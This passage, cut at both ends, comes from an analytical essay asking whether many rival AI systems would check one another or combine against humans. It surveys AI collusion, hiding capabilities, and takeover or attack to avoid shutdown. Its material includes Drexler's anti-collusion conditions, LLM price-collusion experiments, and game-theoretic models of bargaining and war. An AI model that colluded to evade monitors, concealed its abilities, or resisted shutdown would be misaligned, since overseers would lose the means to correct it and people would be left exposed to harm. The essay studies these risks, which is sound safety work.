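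Barak's 2026 essay doesn't repeat the earlier argument that AI's own limits would keep humans competitive, although he doesn't withdraw it either. In 2022 he and Edelman expected a world in which all sides had advanced technology and no system dominated, largely because they thought intelligence had diminishing returns in long-term planning. They were also reassured by scaling laws, which relate an AI system's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, because these suggested that an AI couldn't improve itself without limit just by rewriting its code. In 2026 Barak sees scaling laws as a cause for concern, because few organisations can afford the largest systems. He and Edelman once doubted that boards would trust an AI chief executive, but he now thinks the temptation to give AIs more control for economic or military advantage may be hard to resist.

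This changes what premise 2 requires. Humans with AI tools are safe from being outwitted, whatever governments decide, if chaos limits what any planner can do. But if dispersal has to be chosen, they can hold their own only if enough of them get access to powerful AI and resist handing decisions over to it. Barak says that people have to build and deploy AI with this distribution of power from the start, and that centralised means may not lead to a decentralised future. But he doesn't explain who would make the largest developers share their power, or how anyone could do so without first becoming more powerful than they are.

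## Whether rival AI systems would check each other or combine against humans

Barak's comparison with the American constitution works only if those who hold power restrain each other. The constitution's checks work partly because politicians find it hard to conspire on a large scale, and this might be much easier for AI systems.

Premise 3 contains two claims, that AI systems would not combine against humans and that their rivalry would protect humans as well as the systems themselves. Most of the debate has been about the first. But two AI systems could compete fiercely for decades and still agree to take something from a third party, so people would not necessarily be safe even if AI systems never formed a broad alliance.

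### Agreements, habits and copies

Collusion means that AI systems act together against the interests of the humans they should serve. For example, a supplier and its customer might each have an accounting agent that checks the other agent's figures. The two agents might exchange messages and agree to hide each other's mistakes. They might also do this without an explicit agreement, if each learns that the other will overlook its mistakes as long as it does the same in return. Or both companies might rent the same model, so that the two agents overlook the same mistakes simply because they are copies.

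The companies could catch an explicit agreement by reading the agents' messages. Tacit coordination leaves no messages, so they would have to notice a pattern in what the agents do. Neither method helps much with copies of the same system, which can miss the same errors without coordinating. If a checker misses one serious error in ten, three independent checkers will together miss one in a thousand, but three copies of one checker looking at the same material will still miss one in ten.

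It is less clear whether copies would also work as a team, and Barnett says he has yet to see a strong argument that they would. Much depends on their goals. Two copies of a system that aims for more forests have the same goal, but two copies of a system that aims to keep itself running may have to compete for the same computer. Copies do have the unusual advantage that each can predict the other by considering what it would do itself. A developer can also retrain a model once and send the result to a million copies, changing them all in the same way overnight, which no human organisation can do with its staff.

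### Drexler's conditions

Many people in AI safety have assumed that several superhuman systems would inevitably collude. In 2015 Christiano pointed out that this rests on many unstated assumptions, and said he couldn't assess them until someone made the argument explicit. Drexler complained in 2022 that nobody had done so, and that the belief was still leading people to neglect a promising approach. He wants to ask superhuman systems for help with hard problems, including AI safety, without having to trust any one of them.

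His case rests on six conditions, each of which can make collusion easier or harder.

| Condition | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Actors who must take part | Few | Many |
| Effect of defectors | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless it is complete |
| Resemblance | Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Communication | Any pair can talk freely | Information flows through a few limited channels |
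| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, with little visible |
| Knowledge of these circumstances | Shared | Missing |

Drexler argues that ordinary engineering already favours the right-hand column. People get better answers by asking several systems for proposals and several others for criticism. Designers limit which components can talk to each other, because unnecessary connections cause faults. They can apply the same fixed model afresh to each problem, so it has no memory of earlier dealings and can't build up favours. They can also train each system for its own job without telling it much about the rest of the arrangement.

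For example, an electricity company might ask four AI systems to write software to run its grid, and show each proposal to five critics. Suppose one proposer hides a back door in its code. The back door survives only if all five critics fail to report it, and they would have to do this without talking to the proposer, remembering an earlier deal or knowing who the other critics are. A critic that reports the back door can point to the suspect lines. An engineer then has to check them, because a critic might raise a false alarm to block a competitor's good work.

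Having more critics helps only if they decide independently. If each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a plot, 20 critics will all stay silent 36 per cent of the time, and 100 critics less than 1 per cent of the time. But suppose there is a one in ten chance that similar training has left every critic unwilling to report. Then the chance that they all stay silent is at least 10 per cent, however many critics there are.

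Drexler accepts that for some purposes a designer has to count any number of copies of a system as a single source. He still thinks some precautions would work. Copies that receive no new information from each other can't agree on a new plan, and copies without a shared clock can't time a joint action. Auditors can also save the state of a system and run it many times in slightly different situations, so that a system that means to deceive them would have to do so without knowing which run counts.

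His critics answered that much of this is hard to do in practice. Developers will connect many models to the internet to make money. Language models also learn from largely the same text, so they share a great deal of knowledge whatever their designers intend. Drexler replied that such examples show only that some groups of systems could collude, which doesn't refute his claim that some arrangements reliably prevent collusion.

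### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine twenty entities, all much smarter than humans, that would each do better if they cooperated than if they betrayed one another. He thought it hubristic for people to expect to design a situation in which such entities fail to cooperate. The entities might find a strategy no human has considered, or use a fairly obvious one in which each predicts how the others are likely to behave and cooperates if it expects enough cooperation in return.

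Drexler did not see this as an argument against his proposal. He wrote that dismissing a whole class of promising methods requires something close to a theorem, not general remarks about smart entities. Yudkowsky said nobody should expect a proof. He agreed that some possible set of twenty superintelligences contains a defector, just as some possible superintelligence firmly believes a false sum. But he cared about which systems people can produce with present training methods before it is too late.

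He also conceded that people might get relatively weak AI systems not to cooperate with each other, but asked what those systems could do to stop someone from building stronger ones six months later. Drexler answered that the weaker systems could help build the kind of prepared world he had described in 2019, in which a stronger system arriving later could achieve little.

Yudkowsky also objected that a team of AI systems that watch each other needs the knowledge he would least like an untrusted system to have. To catch deception, an AI must think about other minds, including what they hide and how to detect it. He would rather have a system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds at all.

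The disagreement depends on whether the systems would gain anything by combining. Yudkowsky's twenty entities all prefer the outcome they can reach together. A system that answers one question and then stops gains nothing from a future share of the world, unless training has given it a goal beyond the answer. Barak and Edelman's argument depends on the same point, because they too expect developers to get most of what they want from systems with short-term goals.

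Drexler is right that some arrangements of AI systems can avoid collusion. But a low estimate of catastrophe also requires people to use such an arrangement for nearly all the systems powerful enough to matter, including those that belong to careless companies and hostile governments. This doesn't look prohibitively difficult, but a developer in a hurry will often use the same model as both proposer and critic, and customers want agents that remember them.

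### An economy that nobody designed

Drexler's argument is about groups of systems assembled for a purpose. But the many-AI future that optimists describe is an open economy, in which millions of agents belong to different owners and no one decides which ones may communicate. Such an economy belongs in the left-hand column on several of the six conditions. Agents can communicate over the internet, deal with each other repeatedly and observe what others do. Many of them share a model, and they can all read about how AI systems behave.

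An open economy contains a very large number of actors, but whether this protects people depends on how many of them an attack requires. Suppose an attack needs ten willing systems, and each system has an independent 5 per cent chance of being willing. Among 20 systems there will almost never be ten. Among 1,000 there will be about 50, so an attack is almost certain to find enough recruits if they can identify each other safely. Large numbers therefore help when one defector can ruin the plan, but they increase the danger when a small minority can carry it out. In the electricity company's review, the designer could let a single objection stop a proposal. Nobody can impose such a rule on the world, although good defences would raise the number of systems an attack needs.

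Ownership gives the open economy some protection that a designed group may lack. A bank loses money if it accepts false invoices, so it has good reason to buy an AI that catches them, and a security company can build its reputation by exposing a competitor's dangerous product. These incentives are weak when the loss would fall on someone other than the checking system's owner. If a factory's AI and a waste company's AI find an illegal way to dump chemicals cheaply, both owners profit, and neither has an immediate reason to complain.

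### Trading and merging

AI systems might also have ways to cooperate that humans lack. The cryptographer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs with two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company, being larger, has more trouble getting its managers and staff to pursue the owners' interests. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, because they could create a new AI to serve the goals of both.

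One way to do this is to combine their utility functions. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number that says how much an agent wants it. If the two functions are U₁ and U₂, the new system could maximise

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

where the weight w, between 0 and 1, determines how much each original goal counts. Suppose two AIs are competing for 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 20 units and leave the other 80 to the winner. The stronger AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so it can expect 48 units from fighting, and the weaker one 32. If they merge without a war, the new system could devote 58 units to the first goal and 42 to the second, which gives each of them 10 more units than it could expect from fighting. Neither has to worry that the other will break the deal afterwards, because the deal is now what the new system wants.

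In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai concludes that if AIs can keep peace among themselves by merging, they won't need the laws that protect human property. Hanson had hoped that AIs would protect human property because they would need the same laws to keep that peace. Dai also concludes that, if AIs can merge, efforts to preserve human institutions for AIs to use would probably be futile.

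Many researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that humans can shut them down or change how they work. Dai's other conclusion is that a corrigible system seems unable to merge with one that isn't, since humans would either keep the power to change the combined system or lose it. If merging brings a large competitive advantage, the systems that humans control best would miss out on it, and some developers would be tempted to give up control to keep up.

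Present systems are far from being able to do this. A language model has no written utility function that another system could read. Its behaviour comes from a vast number of learned numerical settings, which even its developers only partly understand. An AI that inspected a potential partner would also have to check that the partner was really running the program it had shown. Even with perfect enforcement, the two would still have to choose one of many possible deals, and threats can make that difficult. However, tools that help humans read an AI's goals might also help AI systems verify each other's, so progress in understanding models could make them safer but also make agreements between them easier.

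Barnett responds to the argument about merging by repeating that coordination will improve gradually and visibly. He adds that coordination mostly means synchronising communication and effort without waste, which gets harder as organisations grow. He therefore thinks that when humans hand over control of the world, AI systems will coordinate only modestly better than people do. If near-perfect coordination comes later, he says, our smarter descendants can deal with it.

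Gradual growth is a good reason to doubt that millions of systems will suddenly merge, but a weaker reason to expect a warning, because tacit coordination can increase without anyone announcing it and companies keep much of what their agents do private. Leaving the problem to our descendants doesn't remove it from the estimate. If humans hand over control in 2060 and the systems combine in 2080, that is still an existential catastrophe before 2100, provided people can't undo it.

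There is already some evidence that agents can coordinate on a large scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by researchers from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, found about 1,200 OpenAI agents that coordinated without approval in July 2026, and none that warned a human. But these agents were closely related and worked on similar tasks, so they are a weak test of how rivals would behave. A better test would mix agents from several developers, give each a different owner with something to lose, and provide an easy way to report misconduct. Researchers could then measure how often agents report each other, and whether they report copies of themselves less often.

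### Rivals who divided the prize

Rival European powers cooperated against weaker peoples many times, and the balance of power among them did not keep them out of Africa. At the Berlin conference of 1884 and 1885, fourteen governments, none of them African, agreed on rules for claiming African land. In 1900 eight powers sent troops to China to put down the Boxer uprising. Two of them, Russia and Japan, were at war with each other less than four years later, and by 1917 most of the rest were fighting one another in the First World War.

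The balance of power could even favour dividing a weaker state. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took a piece of Poland, so none gained much on the others. If Russia alone had expanded, the other two would have had reason to resist, because it would have become stronger than they were. Russia and Prussia took more land in 1793, and in 1795 all three powers divided what remained, leaving no Polish state.

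Suppose two AI systems are equally powerful and humans own resources worth 100 units. If one system tries to take everything, the other should oppose it, because it would otherwise face a much stronger rival. But if each takes 50 units, they remain equal, and neither has a strategic reason to protect the humans. Rivalry therefore protects humans much more reliably from one system acting alone than from two that agree to split the resources.

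Rivalry has sometimes saved a small state, however. In the late nineteenth century Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. Britain and France agreed in 1896 that neither would send troops into the central part of the country without the other's consent. Each preferred an independent Siam to a common frontier with its rival, and Siam was never colonised. Ethiopia also benefited from rivalry, as its army defeated Italy in 1896 partly with weapons bought from other European powers.

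Siam stayed independent, but it was not a party to the agreement of 1896, and by 1909 it had ceded Laos and western Cambodia to France and four Malay states to Britain. The rest of its territory was safe for as long as both powers found a buffer useful. Humans might be in a similar position if each group of AI systems wanted to keep the others from controlling human territory and thought that dividing it would lead to constant disputes. Humans would be better off than Siam if they also had something the rivals needed, or could do serious damage to anyone who attacked.

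The comparison is more pessimistic than the present situation in one respect, because people own today's AI systems and can still switch most of them off, whereas Africans and Asians did not build the European empires or own their armies. The colonial cases are therefore a better guide to a world in which AI systems already act for themselves. A loss of control can also be temporary. Poland became independent again in 1918, after the three empires that had divided it fought each other and collapsed, and most colonies were free by the 1970s. But the empires had depended on the work and obedience of the people they ruled, and AI systems might not depend on people in this way.

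### What happens when language models set prices

Price competition is a familiar case of rivalry protecting a third party. Each seller would like customers to pay more, but loses business if a competitor undercuts it. Collusion removes some or all of this protection. Economists can measure how much remains, so price-setting is a useful small-scale test of whether rival AI systems would check each other or combine against humans.

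Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two AI agents set prices for two competing firms. Both agents used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In each of 300 rounds, an agent saw the prices from up to 100 earlier rounds, along with its own sales and profits. It then set a new price and wrote down plans and insights for its next turn. The agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit. Nobody suggested cooperating or told them that the competitor was an AI, and they could communicate only through their prices.

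In 42 runs, the agents typically settled on prices above the competitive level. When the instructions stressed profit, the agents' total profits came close to what a monopolist would have earned. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless wording made a large difference, so the owners of such agents might raise prices without meaning to.

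Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents avoided cutting prices. They rewound the runs to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause and not just something the agents wrote about. A 2026 version of the study reports that the results also hold for the newer model GPT-5.2.

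Agents can divide markets too. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents controlling two firms chose how much of two goods to produce. Without exchanging messages, each firm largely withdrew from the good that the other could make more cheaply.

These studies mostly used agents based on the same or closely related models, so the results might arise because the agents think alike. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with models from four developers: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lee used the cheapest version of each, with reasoning set to the minimum. In the test, four firms sold similar products that cost 1.00 to make. If each firm does the best it can given the others' prices, they all charge 1.33 and each earns about 0.08 per round. If they act like one monopolist, they charge 2.05 and each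 earns about 0.20. A firm that undercuts the other three by charging 1.50 can earn 0.34 for a while, so each has a strong incentive to do so.

Lee measured collusion by how far average profit had moved from the competitive level to the monopoly level:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A score of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. Eleven combinations of models each played 20 runs of 200 rounds, and the table gives the results for the last 50 rounds.

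| Models running the four firms | Collusion score | Average price | Runs in which prices settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
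| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Mixing models from different developers did not reliably restore competition. The average collusion score was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with one model, a difference that could be due to chance. The most collusive market combined Gemini and Claude, which settled on almost exactly the monopoly price even though their developers compete.

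The market with one model of each kind did come close to competition. This is the best evidence in the experiment that diversity helps, but it is not strong. The difference from the one-model markets looks significant on its own, but after a correction for testing seven mixed markets, a gap that large would arise by chance about 12 per cent of the time. One erratic model, GPT, may also have caused the result, since no market that included it settled in more than 5 of its 20 runs. An unpredictable seller can break up a cartel by accident, without detecting misconduct and acting against it.

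Some of the high prices look more like habit than strategy. In four of the all-Gemini runs, every firm kept its opening price of 3.00, which was so high that each earned less than half the competitive profit. Real cartels usually depend on punishing firms that undercut, but once markets had settled, Gemini and Claude responded to a new undercut with a price cut only about one time in five. Customers were no better off in the all-GPT markets, which had a negative score because prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away.

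Two other findings that Lee cites make the laboratory results more relevant. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that profit margins rose in places with two competing stations after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. In another 2026 experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired OpenAI, Google and xAI models and found about as much collusion between different developers' models as between copies of the same model. Telling the models not to collude made little difference, but enforcement from outside the market reduced collusion.

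Most of these agents were not colluding against their owners. They were told to make money and usually did, at the customers' expense. The experiments therefore don't show that AI systems would turn on the people they work for, but they are better evidence against the claim that rivalry will protect everyone else. Competition failed to protect the buyers even though the agents had every reason to compete and did not form an alliance, exchange messages or aim to harm anyone. The finding about enforcement suggests that somebody outside the market has to protect buyers, as competition authorities do now.

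### Whether rivalry would give an early warning

Some people think that rivalry would help humans in another way, by forcing hostile AI systems to attack before they are ready. An AI that wants the whole world for itself has to defeat humanity and also every other AI with the same ambition. If it waits, it gets stronger, but new rivals appear. Suppose that it has a probability P of defeating humanity, and that there are then N equally strong AIs, itself included, who fight over the result. Its chance of ending up with everything is

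P ÷ N.

Suppose P is 1 per cent today and N is 10, so an immediate attack has a 0.1 per cent chance of complete success. If P doubles and N grows by half every year, the chance after five years is about 0.4 per cent. The AI should then wait almost seven years, until it is nearly certain to defeat humanity. But if N doubles and P grows by half every year, the chance after five years is only 0.02 per cent, so the AI should attack at once, even though it will probably fail. A system whose developer is about to replace it with a new version has even less time.

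In a world with many competing AI systems, people would see attacks by weak systems fail repeatedly long before a strong system succeeded. Some systems might also inform on others, both to get rid of a rival and to win human trust. This makes several stories of slow, secret takeover look less plausible, because they assume that one AI can prepare for years without interference.

Repeated attacks are dangerous even if each one will probably fail. If each has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5 per cent over five attacks and 39 per cent over fifty. A failed attack makes people safer only if they respond to the warning. If every failure leads to better defences that halve the next attacker's chances, the total risk stays below 2 per cent no matter how many attacks follow. An AI might also exploit this response, for example by provoking a rival into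 a small attack so that frightened governments stop new systems from being built.

Rivals might also agree to wait. In one version of the argument, two AIs score 50 each if both wait and gather strength. If one attacks first, it scores 51 and the other scores 10. If both attack, they score 20 each. Each AI then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so cooperation breaks down. But this conclusion depends on the one-point advantage of attacking first. If attacking first were worth 49, two AIs that expected each other to wait would both do so, and humans would get no warning.

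The argument also assumes that each AI wants everything and would refuse a share. An AI that is content with part of the world has less reason to gamble on a 1 per cent chance, because it can make a deal with its rivals instead. Barnett's optimism depends on AI systems being willing to make such deals. The same systems can't be both uncompromising enough to attack too early and reasonable enough to prefer trade, so early warnings and trade are reasons for optimism in different futures.

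## Whether powerful AI systems would keep trading with humans and obeying the law

An AI system willing to share the world with its rivals might also be willing to share it with humans, even if it could take everything they owned. Premise 4 is that it would be willing, because it would gain more by trading and obeying the law than by seizing property. This is Barnett's second argument against a catastrophic takeover, and he thinks it holds even if one group of AI systems becomes strong enough to win.

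Barnett compares two plans for an AI whose goals differ from ours. It could attack and take everyone's property, or it could get very rich lawfully and buy what it wants. Fighting uses up resources, and an AI that isn't certain to win might lose everything. Human weakness doesn't clearly favour an attack either, because an opponent who is easy to beat also poses little threat, so there is less to gain from beating them. Barnett therefore expects AI systems to keep compromising and trading under laws that develop from today's. Humans could become weak compared with AI systems but still keep substantial legal rights and live well on their investments.

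Humans would then be treated well but have little control, which would be an existential catastrophe if they could never change it. So a low estimate depends on AI systems respecting human authority as well as human property, but most of the arguments for premise 4 are about property.

### What the stronger side would accept

War is costly for both sides, so it is puzzling that rational leaders ever choose it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains the puzzle with two people who have to divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each person, so both prefer any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. More generally, if side A wins a war with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B as fractions of what is at stake, both prefer any deal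 in which A's share is between

p − c_A and p + c_B.

Such deals always exist if fighting costs something, neither side likes to gamble, and the sides can divide what they are fighting over.

Suppose an AI side would have a 99 per cent chance of defeating humanity in a war, but would lose 0.5 per cent of the total by fighting. War is then worth 98.5 per cent of the total to the AI side, so it would accept any deal that gives it at least that much, which leaves humans at most 1.5 per cent. Humans would have a 1 per cent chance of winning, and they would probably lose more by fighting than that chance is worth, so they would accept almost nothing to avoid a war. A deal acceptable to both sides could therefore give humans anything from about zero to 1.5 per cent. The table shows how the upper limit changes as the AI side gets stronger.

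| AI side's chance of winning | Cost of war to the AI side | Most that humans can get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 60% |
| 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.15% |

Barnett is right that the ability to win isn't enough reason to attack, since every row has a peaceful deal. A small share could also be worth a lot. If AI made the world economy 1,000 times as large, 1.5 per cent of it would be 15 times today's whole economy. But nothing in the model guarantees that humans get the maximum, and a patient AI side that bargained well could give them much less.

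Control is harder to bargain over than income, because it affects the next bargain. If the AI side gives humans money, its chance of winning a later war may hardly change. If it gives them a working off switch for its data centres, that chance might fall from 99 to 60 per cent, and humans could then demand much more. An AI that foresaw this would rather pay a lot of money than give up a little power. Humans face the same problem, because whenever they trade control for income, they weaken their position in the next negotiation.

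Some kinds of control also can't be split, such as the final say over what AI systems may do. Fearon's example of such a stake is the Spanish throne, in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian war. In principle the rival candidates could have taken turns, but whoever reigned first might have refused to step down. Powell (2006) argues that stakes like this are really a problem of commitment.

### Promises that a growing power can't make

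The same commitment problem arises whenever one side is getting stronger. Suppose humans now own everything, and the AI side would have a 10 per cent chance of winning a war this year but a 99 per cent chance in every later year. Suppose also that humans value this year and all later years together 20 times as much as this year alone. If they fight now, they can expect the equivalent of owning everything for 0.9 × 20 = 18 years, or 16 after subtracting two for losses from the war. If they wait, they keep everything this year but at most 1.5 per cent in each later year, which is worth about 1.3 years in total.

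Both sides would do better if the AI side kept a promise to leave humans 85 per cent for ever. Humans would get 17 years' worth instead of 16, and the AI side would get 3, compared with less than 2 from a war now. But once it is stronger, the AI side will gain by breaking the promise, and humans know this in advance, so they have reason to attack at once. In Fearon's account, a declining power in this position attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, and it may do so even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

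This reasoning treats humanity as one player, which poorly describes a world with many owners of AI. A country that shut down its own AI systems would give up their benefits while its rivals kept using theirs. So it is more likely that nobody acts in time and humans accept a series of worsening deals. A third party that could punish broken promises would solve the problem. Other AI systems might do this, but only if they preferred helping humans to joining the stronger side.

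A large advantage from striking first can also make peace unstable. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the AI side wins 99 per cent of the time if it strikes first but only 60 per cent if humans do, and that war does damage worth 0.5 per cent of the total to the AI side and 20 per cent to humans. To prefer peace to attacking first, the AI side needs 98.5 per cent of the total and humans need 20 per cent, which together exceed 100 per cent. Repeated dealings don't help, because the loser may not survive to retaliate. Fearon doubts that this problem alone has caused many wars between states, and points out that Europe's powers were at peace before July 1914 with the same weapons they had that month. AI could make the advantage larger, since a mass shutdown or a cyberattack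 might take minutes.

Finally, the two sides may not know how strong they are. If both people in the $100 example are sure they would win, each holds out for $80 and they can't agree. States often exaggerate their strength to get a better deal, but an AI may prefer to look weak. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans who would halt any system they knew to be highly capable. If hiding takes little effort and these systems aren't too common, every highly capable AI hides its ability, including the aligned ones. Humans could then miss the moment when they should insist on better terms.

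### An AI that humans might switch off

An AI might attack because it wants to avoid being shut down, even if it has no interest in human property. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models one AI facing one human authority. The AI earns one unit of reward in each period that it runs, and humans shut it down with probability p per period. It can instead take over at a one-off cost C, after which nobody can stop it. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much it values the next period compared with the present one. It does better by attacking if

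C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

The first fraction is what the AI expects to earn after a takeover, and the second is what it expects to earn by cooperating. If γ is 0.99 and p is 1 per cent, the fractions are 99 and about 50, so the AI attacks unless it must give up more than 49 periods of reward to take over. If γ is 0.9 and p is 10 per cent, that threshold falls to under 4 periods. If p is 50 per cent, an AI that values the next period half as much as the present one doesn't attack even if it would give up nothing to do so.

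Humans can make this AI more peaceful by switching it off less often. For the patient AI, reducing p from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent lowers the limit from 49 periods to 8. At p = 0 the AI in this model has no reason to attack, but humans have then given up correcting it, and so have given up control.

The model also assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which favours attack. If a failed attempt meant the end of the AI, the patient AI in the first example would attack only if its chance of success was above 51 per cent, even if the attempt used up no resources. Losing trade with humans would also discourage attack. If a takeover was certain to succeed, the AI would stay peaceful only if it expected the lost trade to cut its earnings by about half or more. Barnett's argument therefore depends on a serious risk of defeat, a large benefit from trade, or some of both. Rival AI systems could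 create that risk as long as they were willing to resist.

Saklakov proves that no stable peace exists in the model if the AI loses nothing by fighting, because humans who foresee this will try to shut it down first. The paper only conjectures that, among many AI systems, a single one with something to gain from seizing power could destabilise the whole world. It has no formal model of that case, and certain success is a much less plausible assumption when many other systems can resist. One AI among twenty that tried to seize power could probably start a conflict, but it might well lose.

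### What competition among AI systems is worth to humans

Peace could still leave humans poorer than they were before AI, because a bargain only has to give them more than they would get without one. Mohseni therefore asks when humans and AI would have a "mutualism", a relationship that leaves both better off than they would be without each other. The argument that such a relationship is unstable has four premises:

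- Mutualism lasts only as long as humans are better off than they were before AI. This is a definition.
- Humans are better off only if they have enough leverage over the AI or the AI cares enough about them. Mohseni derives this from the model.
- Humans lose their leverage as AI becomes more capable. This is an assumption.
- AI systems keep caring about humans only if misaligned versions reliably suffer for it. The model implies this if systems that keep more resources for themselves spread faster.

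Human leverage comes from what humans supply and from the damage they can do. Suppose an AI could produce only a fraction θ as much without human help as with it. An AI that doesn't care about people will then give them at most a share 1 − θ of all resources, because if it gave more, it would keep less than it could produce alone. If θ is 0.8, humans can get up to 20 per cent. If they need 10 per cent to live as well as they did before AI, a deal can satisfy both sides. If θ rises to 0.95, humans can get at most 5 per cent, so no such deal is possible.

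The threat of damage increases the share of output the AI will let humans have, by an amount that depends on how large the damage is compared with the AI's output. If humans can destroy 10 units when the AI could produce 100, the threat adds 10 percentage points to their share. If the AI could produce 10,000, the same threat adds 0.1 percentage points.

If a single powerful AI had all the bargaining power, it might pay humans far less than 1 − θ, just enough to keep human workers and institutions going. In Mohseni's model, competition raises this payment. Several AI systems bid for humans who can work with only one of them, and each keeps raising its bid until winning is no better than losing. That happens when humans get exactly 1 − θ, or 20 per cent at θ = 0.8. This is an advantage of a multipolar world, as long as the bidders don't act together, which copies of one model might do.

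But competition can't raise the human share above 1 − θ, however many AI systems there are. When θ is 0.99, humans get 1 per cent, and when θ is 1 they get nothing. Newspapers once bid against each other for skilled typesetters. After computers took over typesetting, they still competed fiercely but no longer needed typesetters.

Humans also compete with each other. If AI systems can buy the same thing from several groups of people, these groups undercut one another until each is no better off than it would have been with no deal. A small group that controlled something scarce, such as the supply of advanced chips, could keep a large share long after everyone else had lost theirs. So humans could still be doing well on average when most people were not.

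Growth is the best reason to be more optimistic than Mohseni. In the version of the model Mohseni uses for calculations, if AI makes the resources people hold 1,000 times as productive, people need only 0.1 per cent of all resources to live as well as before. A deal between humans and AI systems could then last until the systems could produce 99.9 per cent as much without humans as with them. But people will always need some land, food and energy, and an AI that didn't care about humans, gained nothing from them and had nothing to fear would lose a little by leaving them even that.

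The assumption that humans will lose their leverage could also be wrong. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI could benefit from human work even if it were better than humans at every task. For example, an AI might be better than people at maintaining its own servers, but prefer to pay people to do it because an hour of its computing time is worth more elsewhere. This works only if people don't use too much of the resources the AI is shortest of, such as energy. Mohseni accepts the basic point, but says that it shows only that θ is below 1, and that the value people add has to exceed the share they need. Even if people could always find such work, the income wouldn't give them control. Premise 5 covers how competition affects their place in the economy.

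An AI that doesn't need humans might also leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that humans would then be no worse off than before, as long as the AI could get what it wanted without taking anything they use or outbidding them for it.

### Property rules that AI systems need for themselves

Hanson hopes that AI systems would keep property laws for their own benefit, and that these laws would also cover humans. This doesn't depend on AI systems needing people. Weaker AI systems would have good reason to defend human property rights, because if the strongest systems can take property from humans who are too weak to stop them, they might take it from the weakest AI systems next.

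This argument works best if no obvious line separates those whose property is safe from those whose property isn't, but the line between humans and AI systems is very obvious. In the 1830s the United States protected its citizens' property, and in 1832 its Supreme Court ruled in favour of the Cherokee in a dispute with Georgia. Federal troops still drove most of the Cherokee from their land in 1838, and American citizens didn't conclude that their own land would be taken too.

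Stable property rules would protect human control only if humans also kept the power to make and change them. AI systems that ran the legislature could tax human wealth a little more each year without breaking any law. They could also buy land, newspapers and factories at fair prices until humans owned very little that mattered. Mohseni makes the related point, about institutions in general, that laws protecting humans after they have lost their leverage still need someone to enforce them. If other AI systems do the enforcing, that protection depends on their attitude to humans.

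### AI systems that care about people

Some AI systems might care about people for their own sake, and supporting humanity could take a very small share of their resources. If humans needed 0.1 per cent of all resources and caring systems held a tenth of the total, those systems would have to give up only 1 per cent of what they had. This is a better argument for having many AI systems than competition is, because it applies even when humans have nothing to sell. But the other systems would have to let the caring ones use their resources as they like.

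The disadvantage of giving resources to humans could matter more over time. If uncaring systems grow by 5 per cent a year and caring ones by 4 per cent as a result, the caring systems' size relative to the uncaring ones halves about every 72 years. Penalties could reverse this. Suppose aligned systems leave humans 10 per cent of their resources and misaligned systems leave nothing. In Mohseni's model, if monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 30 per cent of what they have, the expected penalty is 15 per cent and the misaligned systems die out. They spread if monitors catch only a quarter, because the expected penalty falls to 7.5 per cent.

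If the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, they work only while few of those systems are misaligned. With the 15 per cent penalty, the misaligned systems take over once they make up more than a third of the population. But humans are easier to protect when supporting them takes fewer resources. If aligned systems gave up only 1 per cent, even the monitors that caught a quarter would be good enough.

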